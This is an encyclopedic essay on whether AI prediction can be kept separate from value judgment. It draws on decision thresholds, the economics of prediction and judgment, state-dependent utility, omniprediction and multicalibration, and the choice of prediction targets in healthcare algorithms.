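# Can prediction be separated from value judgment in AI systems?

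## The division of labour: machines predict, people value

Many proposals for using artificial intelligence well, or for keeping it safe, have machines predict what is likely and people decide what is good. This division of labour is older than AI and familiar from weather forecasts. A forecaster can estimate a 30 percent chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much of a nuisance the umbrella is, which the forecaster cannot learn from weather data. Whether AI systems can be limited to prediction is partly a technical question and partly a philosophical one. The answer matters for everything from medical software to designs for machines much more intelligent than the people who own them.

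A *prediction* is a probability or an estimate for some fact, given the evidence. The fact can be past, present or future, such as whether a card payment an hour ago was fraudulent or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A *value judgment* is a judgment about what is better or worse, or about how much one outcome matters compared with another. A *decision* is the choice of an action, and it requires both a prediction and a value judgment.

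The standard way to combine them uses *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for the person deciding. To get the *expected utility* of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up:

EU(action) = Σ P(state | evidence) × U(action, state)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, such as rain and no rain. Suppose Ana and Ben see the same forecast. Both rate carrying an umbrella at −2. Ana is on her way to a job interview and rates getting soaked at −10, while Ben is walking home and rates it at −4.

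| | Rain (30%) | Dry (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ana leaves it | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Ben takes the umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben leaves it | −4 | 0 | −1.2 |

Ana should take the umbrella and Ben should leave it, though both accept the forecast. If the chance of rain were 60 percent, Ben should take one too, because his average loss from leaving it would be 2.4. Each has a decision threshold, the probability of rain above which carrying an umbrella is the better choice. Their thresholds differ because they assign different utilities to the outcomes.

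The forecast itself can be good or bad without reference to either of them. A forecaster has good *calibration* when events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time, so that it rains on 30 percent of her 30 percent days. Checking this takes a rain gauge and a calendar, and no opinion about umbrellas. (Calibration is not everything. A forecaster who announces the local average every morning has it, and is not much help.)

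Debates about AI rely on this division in at least four places. Supporters of oracle AI, which only answers questions, hope to get the knowledge of a powerful system without giving it aims of its own. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals, is a similar idea. People who prefer a tool AI, which works out and displays information or options, to an agent, which chooses actions to bring about outcomes, want a person to decide whether to act on the results. In decision support, such as a diagnostic program in a hospital, a professional makes the choice, on the assumption that the software has supplied only the probabilities. In reward modelling, a common step in training language models, values themselves become something to predict. One model learns which outputs people prefer, and its score becomes the goal in training another.

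### The economists' version

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, give the most developed statement of the division. They describe recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they think raises the value of whatever people must add to a prediction before they can use it. In *The Value of Judgment*, a chapter of their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, they also use the umbrella example, and argue that only people can provide judgment, "because only humans can express the relative rewards from taking different actions".

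Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) formalise this division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, starting from the expected-utility formula. Textbook decision theory assumes that the decision-maker already has a utility function. In their model, she has to work it out by thinking, which takes time and effort. Gans (2018), in *Prediction and Judgment*, defines judgment as "the process of determining the value of actions in a given state". A bank will approve a card payment it knows to be honest and refuse one it knows to be fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Similarly, a radiology program might give a mass in the liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real, but somebody must still work out the value of doing a biopsy,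 and of doing nothing, in each case.

Agrawal and colleagues argue in symbols that cheaper prediction makes this kind of thinking more valuable, and a numerical example shows the mechanism. In the example, two states of the world are equally likely. A safe action pays 6 in both. A risky action pays either 10 or 0 in each state, and until the decision-maker has thought about a state, she considers the two payoffs equally likely there. With no forecast and no judgment, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so she chooses the safe action and gets 6. If she has only a perfect forecast, she knows which state is coming but not whether the risky action pays 10 or 0 in it. The risky action is still worth 5 on average, so she still chooses the safe one and gains nothing from the forecast.

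Suppose instead that she can judge at no cost but has no forecast. She takes the risk only if it pays 10 in both states, which happens a quarter of the time, and she averages 7. With both judgment and the forecast, she takes the risk whenever it pays 10 in the state that is coming, which happens half the time, and she averages 8. Judgment therefore adds 1 without the forecast and 2 with it, which makes the two what economists call complements.

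In the model, though, thinking delays the decision, and delay shrinks the payoff. Suppose each state she thinks through multiplies the payoff by 0.8. Without a forecast, the best she can expect from thinking is 5.4, less than the safe 6. With a forecast, she need only think about the state that is coming, and she expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If thinking is slower still, at a factor of 0.7, she would expect only 5.6 even with the forecast, so she never judges and the perfect forecast is worthless again. This is why Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgment are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult".

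Their proof also shows a limit at the other end, which the slogan leaves out. When she judges so quickly that she would think through both states even without a forecast (with these numbers, above a factor of about 0.94), any further gain in speed makes the forecast slightly less valuable, because she needs it less.

Better prediction does not make every kind of judgment more valuable. In the model in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), the decision-maker knows the usual payoffs, and judgment means spotting a hidden opportunity or cost. Suppose a safe action pays 6, and a risky one pays 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, which are equally likely. A hidden opportunity adds 5 to the good outcome, and a hidden cost subtracts 5. Without a forecast, she chooses the safe action, because the risky one pays 5 on average. Discovering the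 cost wouldn't change her choice, but discovering the opportunity would, because it raises the average to 7.5. With a forecast of the good state, she chooses the risky action. Discovering the opportunity then changes nothing, but discovering the cost makes her choose the safe action, because the risky one would pay only 5. In this model, better prediction therefore raises the value of people who notice what could go wrong and lowers the value of people who notice an upside.

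All of this uses "judgment" in a wider sense than "value judgment". The cost to a bank of refusing an honest customer depends partly on whether she takes her account elsewhere, which a bank with good records could predict. How much the bank should care about her embarrassment at the till, beyond the lost fees, is a value judgment. *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (Prat, 2019) gives an example that also mixes the two. A university can train a model to forecast applicants' grades, but it does not know how admitting people with high grades serves its long-term aims, which include its reputation, its finances and graduates who are "inspiring, successful, and ethical". Prat counts the whole problem as judgment, but much of it looks more like a very hard forecast, over decades and with poor data. A machine could get much better at that forecast without settling the value judgment,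 which is how much the university should want famous, rich or good graduates when it cannot have all three.

### When the machine also gives advice

The economists built these models before ChatGPT. In a later interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb concedes that he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Gans maintains in UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise* that a language model is "still prediction", in this case of the next token (a fragment of text). His new textbook keeps to that view, modelling AI as a source of signals for human decision-makers, according to Kasy (2026) in *Review Microeconomics of AI*.

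This division of labour describes the mechanism reasonably well, but it is less accurate about what the user gets. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to carry an umbrella may well get a yes or a no, and either answer depends on somebody's judgment of how bad it is to get wet compared with carrying an umbrella.

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, their fullest treatment since then, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) split judgment in two. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see something worth starting or improving. Payoff judgment, the older idea, is knowing which action to take in a given state. In their model, a better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable, but only sometimes does the same for payoff judgment.

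Their example is a physician who, after making a diagnosis, can identify the right treatment with probability α. Suppose the right treatment is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −5, and an AI tool raises diagnostic accuracy from 70 to 90 percent. Leaving effort aside, the tool adds 3 × α, which is 2.7 for a physician who nearly always knows what to do with a diagnosis (α = 0.9) and 0.6 for one who seldom does (α = 0.2). In this case, the tool and the physician's payoff judgment are complements. But a physician who has the tool may also put in less effort. If the physician hardly looks at the scan and accuracy falls from 70 to 65 percent, the tool may still be worth having for the effort it saves, but it is worth least to the physician with the best payoff judgment.

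Agrawal and colleagues also credit machines with a larger role in judgment than they did before. In 2019 they assumed that working out payoffs is not a prediction problem. In 2025 they write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment", and they model a fully automated system as one that runs on judgment its makers specified beforehand, in code, training data or rules. Such a system cannot adapt to unusual cases as a person can. They conclude that better tools may make full automation less attractive, since the same tools make the flexible human more productive. This conclusion assumes that the automated system's own performance stays fixed while the human's tool improves, and that judgment specified in advance never does better than a person's, and both assumptions seem doubtful.

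The 2018 paper allows that a machine could learn judgment from people. Each time a person overrides the machine because of a hidden cost, the override becomes data, and with enough overrides the machine can infer when such costs arise. Agrawal and colleagues name three obstacles: some events are too rare, some data are private, and workers have reason to sabotage the training of their replacements. Goldfarb repeats the point in the interview, saying that with enough data "you can learn to predict judgment", and credits the idea to Prat. But in the published comment, Prat argues the opposite, that big data analysis cannot solve the problem of judgment.

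They may be talking about different things. A machine might become very good at predicting that Ana puts a soaking at −10, but the value judgment it predicts is still Ana's. If she changes her mind, the prediction has to change to match. Goldfarb takes a similar view when he says that, as long as the machines' purpose is to help people, they will need people to know what people want. But he also warns on Justified Posteriors that a company that picks an AI vendor is handing that vendor its understanding of what matters, and that a few model builders can spread their own judgment very widely by building it into their products.

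### The argument of November 2026

The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken in favour of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

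Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Axios stood by its report. Amodei opposes AI governing society but has a mixed view of AI completing whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also complained that rivals repeat that "AI should be just a tool" while building the same products as everyone else.

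Amodei's line does not separate prediction from value. A self-driving car acts as well as predicts, and someone has decided how its speed past a school should balance the passenger's time against the danger to a child. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better prediction made self-driving cars possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation, so people can write such judgments into the machine beforehand.

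According to Mills, supporters of a handover also use the example of cars, arguing that once statistics show the machine is the safer driver, people should drive less, if at all. This is persuasive where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as better, as they do about fewer road deaths, but much less so where people disagree. It also ignores the value of deciding for oneself, which accident statistics cannot measure. Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anyone who agrees cannot treat a better forecasting record as enough to settle who decides.

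### Three claims and a test

People who say prediction and value are separable may mean any of three things, and it is easy to defend one of them as if that established another.

The most modest claim is that prediction and value judgment are different *concepts*. Someone can believe there is a 30 percent chance of rain without believing that rain is bad. The example of Ana and Ben shows this well, and disputes over AI are seldom about it.

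A stronger claim is that someone can build a predictor and report its predictions without her own value judgments affecting the result. This does not follow from the conceptual difference between prediction and valuing, because distinct things can still be mixed in practice. For example, someone at the weather service has to decide how much drizzle counts as rain. A university may forecast grades because it has them on file, and its officers may then start treating grades as the university's goal.

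The third claim is that people can use a machine's prediction without it shifting their values or taking the decision out of their hands. This could be false even if the prediction were perfectly neutral. In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, there is one way people can lose control of decisions without any mistake or bad faith. A manager overseeing many decisions does best to concentrate on those where her judgment matters most and let the machine's prediction determine the rest, including some she would have decided better herself. She keeps formal authority over all of them, but the machine has what the economists call real authority over many.

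A simple test for whether a prediction contains value judgments is to ask whether it would change if someone's values changed but the evidence stayed the same. The forecast that Ana and Ben share passes this test. But suppose the forecaster notices that people complain about getting soaked unexpectedly and hardly ever about carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so she starts to announce a 40 percent chance of rain when her evidence supports 30. Her forecast now fails the test because it depends on how much she minds complaints. The "someone" can be the forecaster, the company that trained the model, the customer, or the model itself if it has anything like goals. A prediction that fails isn't always flawed, but it is fair to ask whose values influenced it.

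The clause about evidence is there because values properly affect what people investigate. A hospital that comes to care more about missed cancers will order more scans, and its estimates will change because it has learned more. The clause also covers the case in which the thing to predict is somebody's preference. Suppose Ana stops minding the rain, but nothing she has yet said or done reveals it. A model that predicts her umbrella use from her past behaviour will give the same answer as before. That answer is now less accurate, but no value judgment has entered it.

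## Why an exact probability can serve any set of values

Medicine supplies the clearest argument that one forecast can serve people with different values. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, and no further test is available. Treatment makes a patient with the disease better off by an amount B and a healthy patient worse off by an amount C. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when

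p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, and hence

p > C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the patient's decision threshold. It depends only on how much she stands to gain or lose, and p depends only on the evidence about her health. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the most significant advances in medical decision-making.

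Suppose Carla and Dan each have a 15 percent risk of a disease. Both rate the harm of unnecessary treatment at 1, but the disease would harm Carla more.

| | B | C | Threshold | Expected gain from treatment at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 | 20% | 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 |

Carla should have the treatment and Dan should not, and neither has any reason to want a different forecast. They don't need to put separate numbers on B and C, because only the ratio matters. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) describes that ratio as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. The ratio can also be calculated from the lowest risk at which a person would accept an intervention. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer but not below, he considers a missed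 cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, by the reasoning in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (2008).

A single patient needs to know only which side of the threshold the probability is on, as Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*. A report that his risk is below 20 percent would be enough for Dan. It would not be enough for Carla, because her risk might be 15 percent or 5 percent, and she should be treated in only one of those cases. Thresholds can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a forecaster who doesn't know who will use the forecast has to give the exact probability.

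Rousson and Zumbrunn show how much less useful a prediction can become when it is reduced to a yes or a no. They used records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 1,403 died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A model based on sex, age, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure gave each person a probability of such a death. Deciding by these probabilities was better than treating everybody or nobody for people with thresholds between roughly 15 and 50 percent. Rousson and Zumbrunn then converted the probabilities to a yes or a no at a cutoff of 30.6 percent, which maximized the sum of the share of deaths the model caught and the share of survivors it cleared. The answer was still useful to people whose own threshold was near 30.6 percent, but its value fell quickly for others, until they would have done better to treat everybody or nobody. The cutoff alone caused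 this loss, because it committed every user to one ratio of harms.

The argument also holds for more than two actions. Anyone who knows p and her own losses can calculate each action's expected loss and choose the action with the smallest, without going back to the data.

This works only if the probabilities and the utilities describe separate things. Dominitz and Manski, for instance, assume that treatment does not change whether the patient has the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and might have another. Here the "disease" is the second clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so an analyst can easily count it twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. To avoid this, they treat the patient's tendency to clot as certain and compare the risk of a second clot with a separate threshold. That threshold is the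 risk of harm from treatment, divided by the fraction of clots it prevents, and multiplied by how bad the patient considers that harm relative to a clot. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots. Someone who considers a bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5 percent. For someone who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. Values still affect only the threshold, but the analyst has to describe the problem carefully to ensure this.

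### Working back from choices to beliefs

Carla's doctor starts with a probability and utilities and works out a choice. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage worked in the opposite direction, starting from choices. He imagined someone who can rank every possible *act*, where an act is anything that leads to a definite consequence in each state of the world, such as carrying an umbrella or betting on rain. He laid down seven postulates for a consistent ranking. One is that a person who prefers act A to act B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Another is that when two acts have the same consequence in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them.

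Savage proved that anyone whose ranking of acts satisfies his postulates behaves as if she had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that she need not be aware of either. Savage also proved that only one set of probabilities fits her ranking. So it seems that an observer could use any consistent agent's choices to separate what it believes from what it wants in exactly one way, which would help anyone who hopes to keep prediction apart from value.

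The uniqueness clause, however, depends on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state of the world. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that Savage's postulates rule out only some violations of this assumption. They rule out a person preferring soup to ice cream when it rains and ice cream to soup when it is dry. But they can't rule out everything mattering four times as much to her when it is dry, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by four leaves their order unchanged.

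Suppose someone's choices fit a 50 percent chance of rain. They fit an 80 percent chance equally well if her utilities are 0.625 times as large in the rain and 2.5 times as large when it is dry. (Each multiplier is the old probability divided by the new one, 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2.) Here are two acts under both descriptions:

| | Rain 50%, dry 50% | Rain 80%, dry 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A bet worth 10 if it rains, otherwise 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
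| A gift worth 6 either way | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |

The same is true of every other act, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, so no choice she could make would distinguish the two descriptions. The same method works for any other probabilities, as long as none is zero.

Baccelli mentions a version with two currencies. Suppose a trader thinks an election is a coin toss, and that a euro will be worth one dollar if the left wins and two if the right wins. Someone who studies her bets in dollars and assumes a dollar is worth the same whoever wins will conclude that she gives each side a probability of one half. Someone who studies her bets in euros and assumes the same of the euro will conclude that she gives the left a probability of one third and the right two thirds.

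The mistake can be large. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay no more than $10,000 for it. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks recovery is 90 percent likely. But she values money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together (81 times as much, for these figures to be consistent). Paying her to be accurate doesn't solve the problem. Under a common scheme that deducts more money the further her stated probability is from what happens, she would do best, given how she values money, to report a 90 percent chance of recovery.

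Some theorists reply that this hardly matters, because both descriptions predict the same choices. That is fair if the aim is to predict what the wife will buy. But Tsakas imagines an employer who relies on her opinion and will extend her husband's contract only if the chance of recovery is above 80 percent. The employer needs her belief to make his own decision, and people want forecasts from a machine for the same reason. Savage acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann: "The problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it," he wrote, until something better came along.

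Tsakas proposes asking the wife about something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which pill he took, so her bets on the pill reflect her beliefs about it. Say her bets imply a 20 percent chance that he took the placebo if he recovers and a 60 percent chance if he doesn't. The overall chance of a placebo is 50 percent, so her estimate of his chance of recovering in the trial, r, must satisfy 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives 25 percent. Her estimate of his chance of recovering on the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10 percent. She would give him the same chance without the trial.

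Other theorists have tried to separate beliefs from utilities by studying different kinds of choice. Some observe people who can influence the event in question. Baccelli argues that this is not the only solution, because the problem is worst for people who maximise expected utility and less severe for some who don't. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, similarly proves that when people don't maximise expected utility, one can often recover both their beliefs and their utilities from their choices. These results offer limited help to anyone designing a machine to maximise expected utility.

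The problem therefore limits what an observer can learn from behaviour. Someone who only sees a robot drive slowly past a school cannot tell whether it thinks a child is likely to run out or considers hitting one extremely bad. If a machine has a stake in what happens, a reward for accuracy may not bring out its real estimate, just as it failed to with the wife. But a forecaster can still state a probability. When a weather service announces a 30 percent chance of rain, nobody has to infer the number from whether the forecaster brought an umbrella. If anything, state-dependent utility is a reason to ask a machine for its probabilities directly and check them against events, rather than infer them from its behaviour.

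### One predictor for many purposes

Exact probabilities are rarely available. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) notes that learning them from data is impossible in general. With enough details about each patient, for example, no two are alike, so there is no group of identical patients in which to count the sick. In practice, developers choose a *loss function*, a rule that scores how bad each error is, and train a model to make the average loss small. That choice can shape the model in ways that nobody can undo afterwards.

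An example from Gopalan and colleagues can be restated in terms of a harvest. A crop has a 40 percent chance of failing completely, and otherwise its yield is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 100 percent of a full crop. A model that minimises squared error will predict the mean, 54 percent. (The paper prints 0.45, apparently a slip.) A model that minimises absolute error will predict the median, about 83 percent. Neither number determines the other, and an insurer can't work out the chance of total failure from either.

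Their other example shows why Carla and Dan might need different models. In it, a patient's risk of a disease is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two blood markers. The risk is above Dan's threshold of 20 percent when 4x₁ is greater than x₂, so a developer building a model for Dan could use the simple score 4x₁ − x₂ and treat anyone who scores above zero. Two patients with markers (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1) both have a risk of one in six, but they score −0.1 and −0.2. Carla needs to know whether 9x₁ is greater than x₂, and she can't get this by relabelling Dan's score, because it doesn't rank patients by risk.

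Gopalan and colleagues propose training a single predictor first and choosing the loss function later. They call it an *omnipredictor*, and define it relative to a family of loss functions and a comparison class, which is a set of rival rules such as all decision trees of a certain size. A predictor f is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the family, there is a function k that converts its predictions into actions so that

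average loss of k(f(x)) ≤ average loss of the best rule in the class + δ

Here x is what is known about a case, δ is a small margin of error, and the best rule may differ between loss functions. The conversion k uses only the prediction. In the constructions of Gopalan and colleagues, k is nearly the calculation Carla and Dan would make if the prediction were the exact probability. An exact probability meets the definition with δ = 0, for every family of losses and every comparison class. Their constructions come close to this with a predictor that a computer can learn.

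The method depends on *multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to prevent unfair predictions about minorities. Ordinary calibration is too weak. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 15 percent risk and 150 of them are ill. The model is calibrated on this group, but the risk may differ within it. Perhaps 100 of the 400 smokers are ill, or 25 percent, and 50 of the 600 others, or about 8 percent. If Carla doesn't smoke and Dan does, both have made the wrong decision. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) describes multicalibration as a requirement that predictions be unbiased at each predicted value within every group in a large, overlapping collection. If smokers are one of those groups, a multicalibrated model would have to separate them from the rest.

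Gopalan and colleagues extend the idea from groups to rules and prove that a predictor that is multicalibrated for a class of rules is an omnipredictor for that class. Suppose a rival rule gives different doses to patients who all have a predicted risk of 15 percent. Multicalibration means that, among these patients, the rival's doses have almost no correlation with who is ill. If the loss function is *convex*, meaning that the loss from an average dose is never greater than the average loss from the separate doses, this variation cannot help, and the rival might as well give everyone its average dose. The best single dose for a group in which 15 percent are ill is the one calculated from that figure, and the omnipredictor's user already gives that dose. The same reasoning applies at every other predicted value.

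Developers need only a weak learning algorithm to train such a predictor. If some rule in the class is right 70 percent of the time, the algorithm has to find one that is right perhaps 51 percent of the time, and a training procedure can combine many such rules into the predictor.

This is the strongest mathematical support for the claim that someone can build a predictor without her own values affecting it, at least where acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome. She doesn't need to know whether the users resemble Carla or Dan, but she does have to decide how extreme their stakes might be. For most common losses, the proof guarantees a δ of 2αλ, where α is the largest covariance that multicalibration allows between a rule and the outcome, and λ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the action. With α = 0.01 and Carla's stakes (λ = 9), δ is 0.18. For a patient who puts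 B at 90, δ is 1.8, which is more than the entire loss from an unnecessary treatment, so the guarantee is of little use to her unless α is much smaller. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because the bound on α is at least a hundred times looser for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

The developer must also choose the comparison class, and a poor choice can leave the predictor useless. Gopalan and colleagues prove this with an example equivalent to a lamp and three switches, set at random, where the lamp is on whenever an even number of switches is up. No weighted sum of the switches correlates with the lamp, so a predictor that always answers 50 percent is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. Yet using it to guess whether the lamp is on gives the wrong answer half the time. The rule "on if at least two switches are up" is wrong only a quarter of the time,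 but it is outside the class because it applies a cutoff to a weighted sum. A developer who wants the predictor to do as well as such rules has to include them in the class from the beginning. When a predictor doesn't give the exact probability, someone still has to consider which of the remaining errors matter.

Early methods achieved omniprediction through multicalibration, which *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes takes a lot of data. The paper adds that calibration is also sufficient when combined with *multiaccuracy*, which requires predictions to be right on average in each group but not at each predicted value. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, then proved that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so training for it uses more data than necessary. The methods that needed less data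 returned a randomised predictor, so two patients with identical records could get different forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani removed the randomness for *proper* losses, under which a forecaster does best to report her true probability.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) goes further and gives predictors that use no randomness and need no more data than the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors. For multicalibration with error ε, that is about 1/ε³ examples, provided the collection of groups is not too large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 would take about a million examples, compared with about 10,000 to estimate one frequency to the same accuracy. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies how simple an omnipredictor can be when it is built from a few weighted sums of the inputs, a restriction that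 the earlier results do not impose.

Most of these results concern events that either happen or don't. But a patient choosing between operations may care about several outcomes, such as full recovery, chronic pain, disability and death, and may weigh them in her own way. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm for k possible outcomes that needs about 1/ε^(k+1) examples to reach an error of ε. At a rather loose error of 0.1, that means about 100,000 examples for four outcomes and 100 billion for ten. A method that needs fewer examples may exist, but for now the number needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

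## Choosing what to predict

Carla and Dan disagree about treatment, but both want a forecast of the same disease. Often, though, the people who will use a forecast have not decided what it should predict. A model's *target variable* is the quantity it learns to predict. Somebody has to choose it before training begins, and that choice is a value judgment even if every forecast turns out to be right.

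Suppose a hospital has one free place on a programme of extra nursing, and two candidates. Eva will have a hip replaced next year, at a cost of $40,000, and will otherwise be well. Farid has four badly controlled illnesses, but his care will cost only $5,000 because he lives far from the clinic and seldom gets there. A model that predicts cost perfectly would rank Eva first, while one that predicts illness perfectly would rank Farid first. Eva's predicted cost passes the test for hidden value judgments, since it doesn't depend on what the hospital cares about. Ranking patients by predicted cost fails the test, because a hospital that came to care less about money and more about illness would rank them by a different prediction.

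In this example, cost is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want to know, such as who needs care. Other targets, such as "good employee", have an evaluation in their name. Better measurement can improve a proxy, but employers can't use it to determine what makes an employee good.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find them. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent of scores for extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 percent. The manufacturer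 had left race out of the inputs.

The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

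Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other possible obstacles to care, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Any model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap, so more data or a better algorithm would not have removed it.

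To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
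| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy might have thought the choice hardly mattered.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later compared the same kinds of target using a different measure, based on how readily a model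 learns from each group's data. The racial difference among high-risk patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced cost, though differences remained among lower-risk patients.

It is tempting to describe all this as a technical error that somebody has now corrected. But the manufacturer's choice was not foolish. One aim of such programmes is to save money, and predicting cost was the industry's standard practice. The scores were biased as a measure of health, and someone had to decide that health was what they should measure. (Even a hospital that cared only about money might prefer avoidable cost, since these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.)

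The improved target also involves value judgments. A simple count of chronic conditions gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure. It also puts the sickest patients first, though they may not be the ones extra nursing would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the two groups are the same.

### Predicting what is easy to predict

Developers rarely begin with a list of everything that matters and pick the best target from it. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care who had to turn vague ideas, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing, into something a model could predict. They made do with the data they had. They wanted a target to be valid, but they also wanted it to be simple, cheap, usable elsewhere and easy to predict, and when one candidate failed they sometimes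 swapped in another. (Human approval, a common target in training chatbots, has a similar attraction, since ratings are easy to collect.)

Ease of prediction is a strange reason to choose a prediction target, but it appears to have decided the target of a government system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. In 2019 and 2020 their organisation, Eticas, audited a childhood alert system in a Latin American country that they do not name. The model uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children, and every month local offices in pilot areas receive a list of those in the top 5 percent. Officials present the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The auditors examined five candidate targets and found that this one was chosen because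 the model could predict it best.

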